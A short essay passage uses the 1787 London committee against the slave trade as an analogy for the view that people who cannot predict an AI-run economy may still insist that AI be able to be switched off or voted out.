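The Englishman of 1780 may not have been so helpless either. In 1787, twelve men met in a London printing shop and founded a committee to abolish the slave trade. Parliament banned British ships from the trade 20 years later. Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed and whether slavery would have declined without it, so its lasting influence is uncertain. But the twelve men didn't need to predict railways or cotton mills to know that ending the slave trade would be good. People who can't predict what an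 economy run by AI would look like may still have good reason to insist that someone be able to switch the AI off or vote it out.
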